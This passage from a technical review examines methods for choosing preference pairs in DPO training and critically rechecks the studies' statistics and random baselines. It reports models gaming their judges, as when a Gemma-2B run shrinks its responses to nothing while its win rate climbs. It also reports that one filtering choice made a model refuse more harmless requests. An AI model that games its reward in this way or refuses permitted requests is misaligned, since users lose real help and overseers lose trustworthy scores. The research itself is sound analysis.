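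One plausible reason both methods could work on their own data is that the labels differ in reliability. The final answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong, so if the model strongly prefers the rejected solution, the model is probably wrong. In UltraFeedback, the labels reflect GPT-4's ratings and many pairs may be close to ties, so when the model confidently disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong.

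To illustrate this effect with invented numbers, suppose a model has a strongly negative margin on 40 percent of wrongly labelled pairs and 5 percent of correctly labelled ones. If 20 percent of all labels are wrong, two thirds of the pairs with strongly negative margins are mislabelled, and training on them would do more harm than good. If only 1 percent of labels are wrong, about 7 percent of those pairs are mislabelled.

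The labels in Wu and colleagues' data are also imperfect. Checking only the final answer can miss faulty reasoning, and a correct answer in an unusual format might fail to match. For the 1,659 pairs from the older dataset, the additional check established only that the two answers differed. But the language model judge rated the rejected solution as obviously flawed in 3,018 of the 4,134 pairs and as hard to tell from the chosen one in only 59, so the error rate is probably low.

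But label quality mostly explains the disagreement about the bottom of the influence ranking. A mislabelled pair usually points away from the target, and the pairs in the high third all point toward it. Re-scoring seems a better explanation for the top of the ranking. As the model learns a pair it had confidently got wrong, the pair's SAGE score falls and it is less likely to be selected again. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the high third stayed fixed and the model kept training on it.

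Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the two studies also use different losses, scores and measures of success. One could flip the labels of a known fraction of the mathematics pairs and see whether the best pairs to train on shift from the confident errors to the middle of the ranking. Running SAGE on UltraFeedback would also be informative.

### Limiting a pair's influence during training

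Some researchers reduce a pair's effect on training instead of choosing whether to keep or drop it. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed that as DPO training goes on, a small share of the pairs in each batch accounts for more and more of the gradient, while accuracy on held-out pairs stagnates or falls. Their method adjusts the loss in two ways in every batch and needs no target set.

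After the first 30 percent of training, CompassDPO looks for pairs with strongly negative margins and mixes their loss with the loss they would have if the labels were swapped. The mixing weights can average at most 0.3 over a batch, but an individual weight can reach 1, which reverses the label completely. CompassDPO may therefore treat a pair that SAGE would rank first as mislabelled. Liu and colleagues trained on human judgements of which response is safer, where wrong labels are more of a concern than in mathematics.

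The other adjustment pulls the highest 30 percent of losses in the batch down toward the threshold. Liu and colleagues describe this as a soft cap that preserves useful gradients. With their settings, however, a pair can be fully capped if its loss exceeds the threshold by around twice the average excess, even when most margins in the batch are positive. The pair then contributes no gradient of its own, so the cap nearly removes the most extreme pairs from that step.

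On Pythia-2.8B, a judge rated CompassDPO's responses safer than the dataset's chosen responses 59.9 percent of the time, compared with 44.2 percent for ordinary DPO and 40.2 percent for the model before training. When Liu and colleagues randomly flipped 30 percent of the training labels, the rates fell to 55.1 percent for CompassDPO and 41.8 percent for DPO. CompassDPO kept about three quarters of its improvement, while DPO kept about two fifths. Most of the gain came from capping high losses, with less from mixing labels.

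They also compared the cap with leaving out all the high-loss pairs in each batch. Leaving them out made Llama-3.2-3B slightly safer, but lowered its scores on tests of knowledge and conversation and made it refuse more harmless requests. At least some of the high-loss pairs were therefore useful for training.

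## The case for scores that need no gradients

SAGE and CompassDPO score a pair by its log-probabilities, which take only a forward pass, a single run of the model over the text. Some researchers think log-probabilities can also replace influence scores. Computing a gradient requires a backward pass as well and produces one entry for every trained parameter, but an influence score reduces these to one number per pair. If log-probabilities predict that number well enough, there is little reason to compute the gradient. Zhang and colleagues, who make this case in the most detail, propose two measures that need only forward passes and compare them with exact gradient scores.

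### Training on the target and watching the pair

Gradient similarity estimates how much a training step on a pair lowers the target loss. A dot product is the same in either order, so it also estimates how much a step on the target set lowers the loss on the pair. This second effect is much easier to measure, because one training run on the target set provides it for every candidate at once. Zhang and colleagues call the measure LossDiff:

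LossDiff(pair) = loss of the pair under the current model − its loss under a copy trained further on the target set

Suppose the copy takes a single step, so that its parameters are θ − η × ∇target loss. A first-order expansion of the pair's loss then gives

LossDiff(pair) ≈ η × ∇target loss · ∇loss(pair)

This is gradient similarity times the learning rate, so both give the same ranking.

In practice the copy takes many steps. One pass over the main experiments' target set of 12,227 pairs, in batches of 16, takes about 760. Zhang and colleagues defend the approximation on the grounds that DPO's built-in penalty keeps both models close to the reference model. But the penalty limits changes in the responses' probabilities rather than in the parameters, and the expansion can fail even over a short distance if a pair's margin changes by more than about 1.

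For DPO, LossDiff depends only on the pair's margin under the two models, so the error is easy to see. The last column is the slope of the loss at the current margin times the change in margin.

| Margin now | Margin after training on the target | LossDiff | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.69 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −2 | −2.08 | −0.24 |

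The two columns always agree in sign, but not in order or size. LossDiff can't exceed the pair's current loss, but it can be arbitrarily negative. The pair in the last row has a gradient score near zero because the model has already learned it, but LossDiff ranks it near the bottom. This may favour LossDiff, since a developer cares about more than one step. But the swap between pair and target holds only to first order, so after hundreds of steps the target's effect on the pair may not match the pair's effect on the target.

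The derivation also requires the copy to start from the current model. The published description would allow it to start from the reference model too, but then LossDiff would also reflect whatever the current model learned during its warm-up.

### Why the margin follows influence at first

The other measure is the margin itself, which Zhang and colleagues call the implicit reward margin (IRM). It doesn't use the target set, yet early in training it had a correlation of 0.67 with gradient similarity on Llama-3.2-1B. LossDiff's correlation with gradient similarity reached 0.77 on Qwen3-0.6B-Base.

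A positive correlation for the margin is a little surprising because the weight β(1 − σ(m)) falls as the margin rises. If two pairs have the same difference vector, the one with the larger margin has the smaller score. Zhang and colleagues explain the correlation by saying that training on a pair raises its margin and that the target loss also falls as margins rise, but they leave out the effect of the weight.

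The linear approximation that Cai and colleagues use for DPO gives a fuller explanation. If the training pairs resemble the target pairs, the warm-up will have moved the parameters roughly along the target direction t. Write that movement as k × t. Under the approximation, the margin is then m ≈ βk × (d · t), and putting this into the gradient score gives

score(pair) ≈ m × (1 − σ(m)) / k

Under these assumptions, the margin alone determines the influence score. The score is negative when the margin is negative, and it rises with the margin to a peak at about 1.3. It then falls toward zero because the model has already learned the pairs with larger margins. A pair with a margin of 3 has about half the score of one with a margin of 1.3.

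The correlation should therefore weaken as training spreads the margins out. By the fifth epoch on Llama-3.2-1B it had fallen to 0.06, while the correlation for LossDiff had fallen much less. Memorization of wrong labels probably also contributes to the drop.

The assumption that the warm-up moves the model toward the target also limits where the margin is useful. The assumption was safe in these experiments because the target set was a held-out part of the dataset used for training. But if a developer wants to stop a model from complying with harmful requests, a warm-up on general preference data may hardly move the model in the relevant direction, and the margin would then be of little use for that target. LossDiff doesn't have this problem because the copy trains on the target set.

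Both measures need the warm-up because every margin starts at zero. If only the copy has trained, LossDiff varies between pairs only because their margins under the copy differ, so it doesn't measure what the current model still has to learn.

### Agreement with the exact scores

Zhang and colleagues combine the two measures in a rule called LossDiff-IRM, which keeps a pair only if its LossDiff and its margin both fall in the middle of their ranges. This follows the truncated influence function, which also discards both ends. They expect the combination to work better because the measures make different errors, which may partly offset each other.

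To test this, they compared each selection from the 5,000 training pairs in their three-way split with the one made by exact truncated influence. They measured the overlap coefficient, the number of pairs two selections share divided by the size of the smaller selection. After one or two epochs, it was between 0.70 and 0.78 for LossDiff-IRM and between 0.60 and 0.70 for either measure alone.

These numbers look high partly because large selections overlap a lot by chance. If the larger selection keeps a fraction a of the dataset and is unrelated to the smaller one, it will contain about a fraction a of the smaller one's pairs, so the chance level of the overlap coefficient is a.

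Zhang and colleagues don't state the fractions for this test, although their values give a good clue. All ten overlaps reported for the combined rule, over two models and five epochs, are multiples of 1/3,000 to the four decimals given. That would be a strange coincidence unless the smaller selection had 3,000 pairs, or 60 percent of the dataset, which is also the size of the overlapping groups in their other experiments. The larger selection can't be smaller than that, so the chance level is at least 0.60. (In the benchmark runs, each measure alone usually kept 80 percent. That would put chance at 0.80, above every reported overlap, so the bands in this test were probably narrower.)

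The table uses 0.60 as the chance level. The last column gives the distance covered from chance to perfect agreement.

| Selection compared with exact truncated influence | Model | Epoch | Overlap | Share of the way from chance to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LossDiff-IRM | Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 1 | 0.78 | 45% |
| LossDiff-IRM | Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 0.70 | 24% |
| LossDiff alone | Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 1 | 0.70 | 24% |
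| LossDiff alone | Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 0.66 | 15% |
| Margin alone | Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 1 | 0.69 | 22% |
| Margin alone | Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 0.60 | 1% |
| Margin alone | Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 0.55 | Below chance |

In the best case, the combined rule and exact influence share 2,346 of 3,000 pairs, while unrelated selections would share 1,800. Chance alone would rarely move the overlap by more than 0.01, so the two do agree, but much less closely than Zhang and colleagues claim. If either selection kept more than 60 percent of the pairs, the agreement is even weaker.

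The below-chance result fits the formula in the previous subsection. A pair with a very large margin is at the top of the margin ranking, but its influence score is near zero, which often puts it in the middle of the influence ranking. Keeping the middle of one ranking therefore discards many pairs from the middle of the other.

A high correlation between two scores also implies less agreement on the middle band than one might expect. Correlation mostly reflects whether the scores agree on which pairs are high and which are low, while the middle band depends on whether they agree on which pairs are extreme and which are ordinary. If two normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.8, their middle 60 percent bands share only about 76 percent of their pairs. At a correlation of 0.66, they share about 70 percent.

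### Results on UltraFeedback

A selection can still be useful if it differs from the exact one. Zhang and colleagues trained five models, from Pythia-410M to Llama-3.1-8B, on UltraFeedback with both DPO and SLiC. They held out 20 percent of the pairs as the target set and selected from the other 48,908. LossDiff-IRM kept 64 percent of them for the three largest models, 52 percent for Pythia-1.4B and 56 percent for Pythia-410M. (The 52 percent doesn't fit the stated cuts, because two selections of 80 percent each must share at least 60 percent of the dataset.)

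A language model judged each trained model's responses against those of its own starting model, with ties counting as half a win. The four benchmarks were 1,000 UltraFeedback prompts, AlpacaEval, the 500 difficult prompts of Arena-Hard and the 80 questions of Vicuna-Bench. The only length controls behind the "length-controlled" win rates were a 512-token limit and an instruction telling the judge to ignore length.

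On the UltraFeedback prompts, Llama-3.1-8B won 77.61 percent of comparisons after DPO on all the data and 74.83 percent after training on a random 64 percent of it. Keeping the pairs with the largest gap according to an external reward model gave 82.68 percent, and LossDiff-IRM gave 83.97 percent. The table lists the DPO win rates on AlpacaEval, including those for versions of LossDiff-IRM that use only one of its two measures.

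| Model | All data | Random | GPT-4 score gap | Reward-model gap | LossDiff only | Margin only | LossDiff-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.41 | 75.93 | 81.09 | 83.76 | 84.36 | 77.25 | 87.08 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.85 | 64.12 | 63.81 | 69.35 | 68.10 | 63.88 | 71.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 67.05 | 64.03 | 67.10 | 70.91 | 72.44 | 72.38 | 76.03 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66.17 | 68.16 | 70.96 | 70.83 | 75.75 | 74.41 | 76.43 |
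| Pythia-410M | 73.51 | 76.62 | 79.81 | 80.64 | 82.21 | 82.96 | 85.16 |

LossDiff-IRM comes first in every row, and with SLiC it also comes first on most benchmarks. The headline gains are relative percentages. The 11.42 percent reported for Llama-3.1-8B is an average gain of about 8.8 points. For Qwen3-8B-Base the reported gain is 15.14 percent, but averaging the four benchmarks in the same way gives 11.2 percent, or 6.9 points. The Pythia models gain between 11 and 12 points.

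The 1.3-point lead over the reward-model filter for Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback could be chance, because the standard error of a win rate near 84 percent on 1,000 prompts is a little over 1 point. The leads on the Pythia models are mostly larger, but the filter's reward model has only 1.4 billion parameters, and a better one might close the gap. The comparison matters for the paper's broader claim that a pair's quality depends on the model that trains on it, because the filter recovers more than half of the gain in both 8-billion-parameter rows without using any information about the model being trained.

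The results for single measures are also evidence against the margin. On the two largest models, selecting by margin alone gave almost the same result as training on everything, or slightly worse. On the Pythia models, it worked about as well as LossDiff. This may be because the larger models were trained with LoRA at a much higher learning rate, which may have pushed many margins past the point where they follow influence. The comparison with the combined rule isn't quite fair, since the single measures usually kept 80 percent of the pairs, a different share from the combined rule. The shares matched for SLiC on Qwen3-8B-Base, where both LossDiff alone and the combined rule kept 64 percent. LossDiff reached 65.27 percent on AlpacaEval, compared with 67.58 for the combined rule.

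Zhang and colleagues also compared LossDiff-IRM with other methods that change the data. One of these, RS-DPO, samples new responses and uses a reward model to pick the pairs. On Qwen3-8B-Base, RS-DPO did better than LossDiff-IRM on AlpacaEval (74.07 to 71.52) and Vicuna-Bench but worse on the other two benchmarks. On Llama-3.1-8B, LossDiff-IRM did better on all four.

### The pairs that the rule drops

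If the rule finds poor training data, a model trained only on the pairs it drops should do badly. Llama-3.1-8B had a win rate on UltraFeedback of 64.25 percent when trained on the dropped pairs, compared with 77.61 percent when trained on all the data. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the win rates were 54.82 and 61.41 percent.

Another experiment in the same paper largely rules out the dropped set's size, about 36 percent of the data, as the reason for its weaker results. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on the target set, a smaller set of 12,227 pairs that represents the whole dataset. These models reached win rates of 72.77 percent for Llama and 61.73 percent for Qwen. Models trained on the dropped pairs scored about 7 to 9 points lower, so those pairs are worse than ordinary ones. Their win rates were still above 50 percent, which means that training improved the starting model, so most of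 the dropped pairs are probably weak examples and not harmful ones.

The same experiment also counters the objection that LossDiff-IRM has an unfair advantage because it uses the target set as extra data. Adding the target set to the ordinary training data lowered Llama's win rate from 77.61 to 75.16 and hardly changed Qwen's.

### Noise in the target set

Zhang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 10 to 40 percent of the target pairs and ran the selection again. On UltraFeedback, the win rate for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 83.97 to 79.02 percent with 40 percent of the pairs swapped, still slightly above the rate from training on all the data. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it fell from 67.32 to 63.90 percent, though not steadily.

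This test is milder than it sounds. At small margins, swapping a target pair reverses its gradient, so if 40 percent of the labels are wrong, the mean target gradient shrinks to about a fifth of its length. Its direction stays roughly the same because random errors average out over 12,227 pairs, and its length doesn't affect the ranking. A bias shared by the annotators, such as a preference for long answers, would change the direction, but the experiment didn't include one.

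The rule is also insensitive to wrong labels because it cuts the same percentage from each end of the ranking. Reversing every target label changes the sign of every first-order score and reverses the ranking, but the middle 80 percent stays the same. To first order, then, LossDiff-IRM would choose the same pairs for a target and for its opposite. The rule therefore seems to avoid pairs on which the target has a strong effect either way, rather than keep pairs because they help with the target.

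Exact truncated influence with equal cuts has the same property, and the two methods performed about equally well in the one experiment that compared them. For Pythia-410M, LossDiff-IRM's win rates were 86.14 percent on UltraFeedback and 85.16 percent on AlpacaEval, both within about a point of the exact method's. A random selection of the same size reached 76.03 and 76.62 percent. The two methods may still have chosen different pairs, and Zhang and colleagues don't report their overlap on this model. Perhaps most of the gain comes from a smaller group of bad pairs that both methods drop. Adding back the pairs that only one of them dropped would test this.

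### Opposite rules for the same margin

Other researchers also select pairs by margin but disagree about which margins to keep. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the pairs with the smallest margins, as the simplest form of SAGE does. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, keep those with the largest. Both groups report that training on 10 percent of UltraFeedback can beat training on the full dataset.

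Qi and colleagues argue from the size of the gradient that pairs with a margin of zero should teach the model the most. Among margins of at least zero, the factor 1 − σ(m) is largest at zero, where the model is least sure which response is better. But their method ranks pairs by signed margin, so those with negative margins come first, and the argument doesn't cover them. If more than a tenth of the pairs have negative margins, a 10 percent selection will contain only those pairs. Qi and colleagues themselves call negative margins undesirable because the preference is inverted.

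Deng and colleagues are more worried about wrong labels. They model a label as the result of a true difference in reward plus some error. The errors make the labels less consistent, so a model fitted to them learns reward differences that are too small. Pairs with large measured margins are less likely to have the wrong label, and their errors tend to exaggerate the true difference, which works against the shrinkage. To avoid relying on a single measurement, they convert the DPO margin and the margin from an external reward model into probabilities p₁ and p₂ that the label is right, and combine them:

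p = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

A pair that scores 0.9 from one source and 0.1 from the other gets a combined score of 0.5, so a high margin from one source doesn't outweigh a low one from the other. The two types of margin were only weakly correlated on UltraFeedback, which is a reason to use both. The DPO margins come from a small model trained briefly on a random sample, so for most pairs they show how well the label fits the general pattern rather than whether the model has memorized it.

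As with the confident errors that SAGE favours, the margin alone can't separate difficult pairs from mislabelled ones. LossDiff can help by showing how training on a reliable target set changes the margin. If a low margin rises, the label agrees with the target and the pair is probably difficult. The label is more likely to be wrong if the margin falls further. Using LossDiff this way would mean treating its high and low values differently, which LossDiff-IRM does not do.

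### Preference variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, score prompts instead of pairs. (They are not the team behind ProDS.) For each prompt, they sample five responses from the model and have a reward model rate them. They convert every difference in reward r into a preference probability, σ(r of one response − r of the other), and take the variance over all pairs of responses:

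preference variance = average of (preference probability − ½)²

The mean probability is always ½, because each pair counts in both orders. The variance is zero if all responses are equally good and approaches 0.25 if every comparison is one-sided. Computing the variance requires generating text, but no gradients, target set or preference labels. A developer can therefore use it to select prompts before annotation and pay for labels only on those prompts.

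The justification is a bound on the length of the DPO gradient for a prompt:

length of gradient ≤ C × (preference variance)^(1/3)

where C is proportional to β, the maximum response length, and a limit on how strongly the model's outputs depend on its parameters. In the theorem, the reward is the model's own implicit one.

The proof divides the response pairs by a threshold c. If a pair's preference probability is within c of ½, its weight is nearly constant. Exchanging the two responses reverses the difference vector, so the constant part of the weight cancels in the average over both orders. The remainder is at most proportional to c. Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of all other pairs to the variance divided by c². Choosing c to minimize the sum of these two bounds gives the cube root.

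That cancellation is a serious problem for applying the bound to preference data. It happens because the proof draws both responses from the model and calls one chosen regardless of which is better. In a labelled dataset, the better response is always the chosen one, so the difference vectors don't cancel. Before training, every implicit reward is zero, so the variance is zero for every prompt. The bound would then give a gradient of zero, but every labelled pair has a weight of β/2 and DPO starts to learn.

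Even where the bound holds, it is loose. Cutting the variance from 0.25 to 0.01 lowers the bound by a factor of only about 2.9. Guo and colleagues also extend the bound to variances computed with an external reward model by adding error terms to the variance. One of these terms is twice the largest disagreement between the implicit and external rewards over all possible responses. A disagreement of 0.13 on one response makes this term larger than the maximum variance, so the extended bound can easily be uninformative.

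A bound on a gradient's size also doesn't show its direction. Reversing every judgement of the reward model turns each probability p into 1 − p and leaves the variance unchanged. Guo and colleagues give "How to hack a computer?" as an example of a prompt with high variance, since some responses comply and others refuse. Training on it could push a model strongly toward either behaviour, depending on the label. Preference variance may indicate where a label matters, but it can't replace a target set or a check on the labels.

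In the paper's best-known result, training on the top 10 percent of UltraFeedback prompts outperformed training on the whole dataset. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, with and without a correction for response length, and on Arena-Hard. They call the labels human annotations, although UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4. The table shows win rates in percent.

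| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Top 10% of prompts | 34.3 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| All prompts | 32.5 | 36.4 | 28.8 |

The gains over the full dataset are 0.6 to 1.8 points, and Guo and colleagues give standard errors of 1 to 2 points for each figure. The selected prompts therefore did about as well as the full set, which would save a lot of annotation. But the experiment didn't include a random 10 percent of the prompts for comparison, so we can't tell whether the saving depends on preference variance.

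Their experiments with half of the prompts do include random selections. In these, the reward model also supplied the labels, marking the highest-rated response as chosen and the lowest-rated one as rejected. Across two models and two datasets, the top half beat a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points in length-controlled win rate. The theory predicts that prompts with low variance produce only small updates, but the bottom half did better than this suggests. For Llama on UltraFeedback, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 24.8 to 34.8 percent, compared with 34.9 for a random half and 36.2 for the top half.

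## Whether scored pairs beat randomly chosen ones

A scored subset can match the full dataset even if the score is useless, because a random subset often matches it too. Zhang and colleagues ran DPO on their UltraFeedback target set, which is a quarter the size of the main training set and close to a random sample of the same data. Three of their five models came within a point of the win rate they reached when trained on the main set. Testing a score therefore requires comparing the pairs it selects with the same number of randomly chosen pairs. Many of the studies include such a baseline, but often in a form too weak to show whether a difference of a few points is real.

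### What a fair random baseline needs

The scored and random subsets need the same number of pairs, and the models trained on them need the same starting point, settings and number of updates. This is easy if selection happens once, before training. It is harder for methods that select during training, because the random baseline then has to match everything about the method except the score. SAGE, for example, also moves from easy pairs to difficult ones and keeps a shrinking share of each pool. Wu and colleagues compare it with training on a random subset of the same size, which doesn't separate the effect of the score from that of the schedule. The schedule may matter a little, since removing the difficulty-based pools from SAGE lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points on four benchmarks. Picking pairs at random from the same pools, on the same schedule, would isolate the effect of the score.

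A fair test also needs several random subsets and several training seeds (the seed fixes the order of the pairs and other random choices). If changing the subset shifts the result with a standard deviation of 0.6 points and changing the seed shifts it with a standard deviation of 0.7, the average of five runs with different seeds on one subset has a standard error of 0.68 points, because averaging over seeds doesn't reduce the variation due to the subset. Using a different subset for each run reduces the standard error to 0.41. Redrawing matters most for small subsets because they overlap less. Two random subsets that each contain 5 percent of a dataset share only about 5 percent of their pairs, compared with about 64 percent for two that each contain 64 percent.

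Comparing scored pairs with random ones is fair only if the evaluation wasn't used to choose the pairs. If researchers try several score cutoffs, keep the one that does best on a benchmark, and then report that benchmark, the scored subset gets several attempts and the random subset gets one. Testing on the target set, or with the same metric used to pick the pairs, similarly favors the scored subset.

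### How chance can hide or imitate a gain

In Wu and colleagues' five-seed experiment on the smallest model, average accuracy had standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.8 points. If 0.7 is typical, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √2, or about 1 point.

A run on scored pairs will finish at least 1 point ahead of a run on randomly chosen pairs 16 percent of the time even if the score is useless. If the score truly adds 1 point, the scored run will fail to finish ahead 16 percent of the time and will appear to gain 2 points or more another 16 percent of the time. A study needs about eight runs of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 1 point at the usual 5 percent significance level.

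Tuning makes false gains more common. If a researcher tries four cutoffs for a worthless score, runs each once, and compares the best with one run on randomly chosen pairs, the chance of a lead of at least 1 point rises from 16 to about 37 percent.

Win rates can vary much more than accuracy. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports win rates for models trained on randomly chosen pairs, with three seeds for each of 27 combinations of model, dataset and judge. The median standard deviation across seeds was 2.9 points, so two runs would typically differ by about 4 points through chance alone. An interval computed by resampling test prompts includes none of this variation, however many prompts there are.

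### The studies side by side

In the table, a positive difference means that the scored pairs did better than the same number of random ones.

| Study | Selector | Loss | Model | Random runs | Difference from random, in points | Does an interval cover retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Aranguri | LESS, to remove pairs | DPO | OLMo 2 7B | One at each size | Harmful responses cut by a further 3.0, 5.1 and 0.9 at 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 pairs | No, only test prompts |
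| Fein and Aranguiz-Dias | Influence function, to remove pairs | Reward model's logistic loss | Llama-3.2-1B | Not stated | Higher accuracy at 10% removed | No, only test pairs |
| Wu and colleagues | Adapted LESS | NCA | Qwen2.5-1.5B | One | +1.2 accuracy | No interval |
| Wu and colleagues | SAGE | NCA | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Five seeds | +2.0 accuracy | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | LossDiff-IRM | DPO | Five, 410M to 8B | One reported per model | +7.0 to +11.5 win rate | No interval |
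| Oh and colleagues | Entropy, then margin | Online DPO | Four, 1.7B to 7B | Three seeds | −37 to +23 win rate | Yes, as a standard deviation |

Only two rows in the table cover retraining, and neither of their selectors uses a target set. The table therefore doesn't show how much the gains it reports for influence scores and their substitutes would change in a second training run.

LossDiff-IRM beat the random subset for all five models, with both DPO and SLiC, on all four benchmarks. Its average lead across these ten comparisons was about 10 points, which is too large to be chance even if single runs vary as widely as they did for Oh and colleagues.

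Tuning could account for part of the gain. Four cuts for each of two measures give up to sixteen combinations. At that level of variation, the best score among sixteen equally good combinations would be about 5 points above their average by chance. But Zhang and colleagues kept the same 64 percent of the data for three of the five models, which suggests that they did not tune the cuts freely for each model.

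### Removing one behaviour and raising general quality

The evidence for scores is clearest when the aim is to remove one narrow behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri tried five rankings: LESS, two that use activations and two based on a language model's ratings. They used each ranking to remove 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 pairs in separate runs, producing fifteen retrained models. These models had harmful response rates of 2.9 to 5.9 percent, compared with 6.7 to 8.2 percent for three models retrained after random removals. If the rankings were no better than random removal, the chance of all fifteen rates falling below the other three would be about 1 in 816. The rankings share a target, so they aren't fully independent evidence, but retraining noise is very unlikely to explain this pattern.

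Random removal is a weak baseline for this task. If 2,000 of the 378,341 pairs caused the behaviour, removing 3,000 at random would take out about 16 of them. Removing pairs by a score that finds half of the responsible ones would take out 1,000.

The results for label swaps are less clear. At 12,000 swaps, three of the five rankings left a higher harmful rate than random swaps did, but at 30,000 swaps all five left a lower one.

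Results are mixed for general quality, which depends on many pairs at once, and a random subset keeps its share of all the useful ones. Across five seeds, SAGE beat random selection by 2.0 points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1 to 3 points. In single runs on four models, it led by 0.9 to 2.4 points, excluding the two smallest benchmarks. It also beat random selection on three tests outside mathematics by an average of 2.4 points, also in single runs. Adapted LESS led random selection by 1.2 points, about the difference expected between two identical methods. Choosing prompts by preference variance also beat using random halves, but sometimes only barely. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's test of influence pruning was too small to be conclusive.

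### *Random Is Hard to Beat*

Oh and colleagues tested whether choosing pairs by score makes better use of a fixed number of labels than choosing them at random. They used online DPO, which creates the pairs during training. At each step, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, a selector picks pairs of them, and a judge labels only the chosen pairs. The model then trains on these with the ordinary DPO loss.

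Their selector, active preference learning, has two stages. It first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, which it estimates as

entropy(prompt) ≈ −(average log-probability of the sampled responses)

It then takes the pairs from these prompts that have the largest absolute margin. "Uncertainty-based" describes only the first stage, because the second picks pairs on which the model already has a strong preference, right or wrong. The entropy formula also sums log-probabilities over tokens, so as written it favours prompts that lead to long answers.

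The models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each trained for one epoch on the chosen responses in its dataset, then for 625 steps of online DPO with LoRA. The prompts came from 10,000 examples each of harmlessness data, helpfulness data and UltraFeedback. The judges were a small, weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one specialized in safety (Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. The win rate is against the model before online DPO, according to the same judge that labelled the training pairs. This inflates the win rates, but for both methods.

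The table gives the win rate with active selection minus the win rate with random selection, in points, for the three smaller models.

| Data and judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | +1.2 | +0.3 | +21.0 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | +22.8 | −1.2 | +18.5 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | −4.4 | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | −7.0 | −18.7 | −3.4 |
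| Helpfulness, DeBERTa | −4.6 | −1.3 | −11.3 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | −20.5 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | −36.8 | −11.2 | −15.2 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | +7.5 | +18.9 | +3.0 |

On UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B did worse with active selection than with random pairs under all three GPT-5 judges, by 4.3 to 6.5 points. Its win rates were between 53 and 58 percent with random pairs and between 49 and 52 percent with active selection, so training on the selected pairs hardly improved the model.

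Active selection beat random selection in 10 of the 27 comparisons. Oh and colleagues conclude that it brings "negligible improvements", which somewhat overstates how well it did. Random selection won all six comparisons with a GPT-5 judge, in some cases by several standard errors. The large positive numbers in the table come from random runs that collapsed, rather than from gains by active selection.

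### Collapsed runs and the Gemma-2B exception

A model can learn to score well with a judge while giving useless responses. In a Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to none by step 500, while the win rate rose above 70 percent. When asked what naphthalene does, Llama-3.2-3B, trained with the DeBERTa judge, responded with a claim about an election. To catch such cases, Oh and colleagues also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

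The researchers think active selection helped in one case, Gemma-2B on the harmlessness data. With random pairs, the model lost an average of 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy under the Beaver judge and 12.4 under DeBERTa, while its accuracy hardly changed with selected pairs. The standard deviations across the random runs were 15.9 and 14.1 points, which is consistent with one of three runs losing nearly 30 points and the other two losing far less.

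The same pattern appears in six of the 27 random conditions and three of the 27 active ones. On harmlessness, three collapses occurred with random pairs and none with active selection. If selection had no effect, all three would still occur with random pairs about one time in eight. On UltraFeedback, each method had three collapses. One of the active ones was Llama-3.2-3B with the DeBERTa judge, which lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection protects weak models more than strong ones, but there is little evidence for this, since Llama had the same large gap as Gemma on harmlessness with DeBERTa. Selection may protect against collapse, but establishing this would take more than three seeds.

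Random selection has the higher win rate in 16 of 20 comparisons, excluding seven others in which either method seems to have had a collapsed run.

The second stage of the selector may explain both results. When a pair has an absolute margin of 2 and the judge agrees with the model's preference 80 percent of the time, the pair's expected weight in the DPO gradient is

β × (0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.88) ≈ 0.27β

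compared with 0.5β for a pair at zero margin. Choosing large margins would then make the updates smaller, unless those pairs also have longer difference vectors. Smaller updates would give lower win rates and, in most cases, less damage from a bad judge. With GPT-5-mini on harmlessness, active selection did in fact give lower win rates and better benchmark accuracy for all three models. Comparing the two methods at equal distance from the starting model would show whether selection adds anything beyond gentler training.

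### Does the explanation apply to fixed datasets?

Oh and colleagues give two reasons why random selection does well. Modern pretrained models need little steering, so almost any reasonable sample of comparisons will do. The candidates also come from the current model, so they already suit it and a selector can improve little.

The first reason should apply to fixed datasets too, since the models are the same. Most of the models gained little from training on all of UltraFeedback instead of a quarter of it, which supports this. But LossDiff-IRM beat a random subset of UltraFeedback by a wide margin. So selection can still help when a dataset has far more pairs than a model needs, if some of the pairs are bad.

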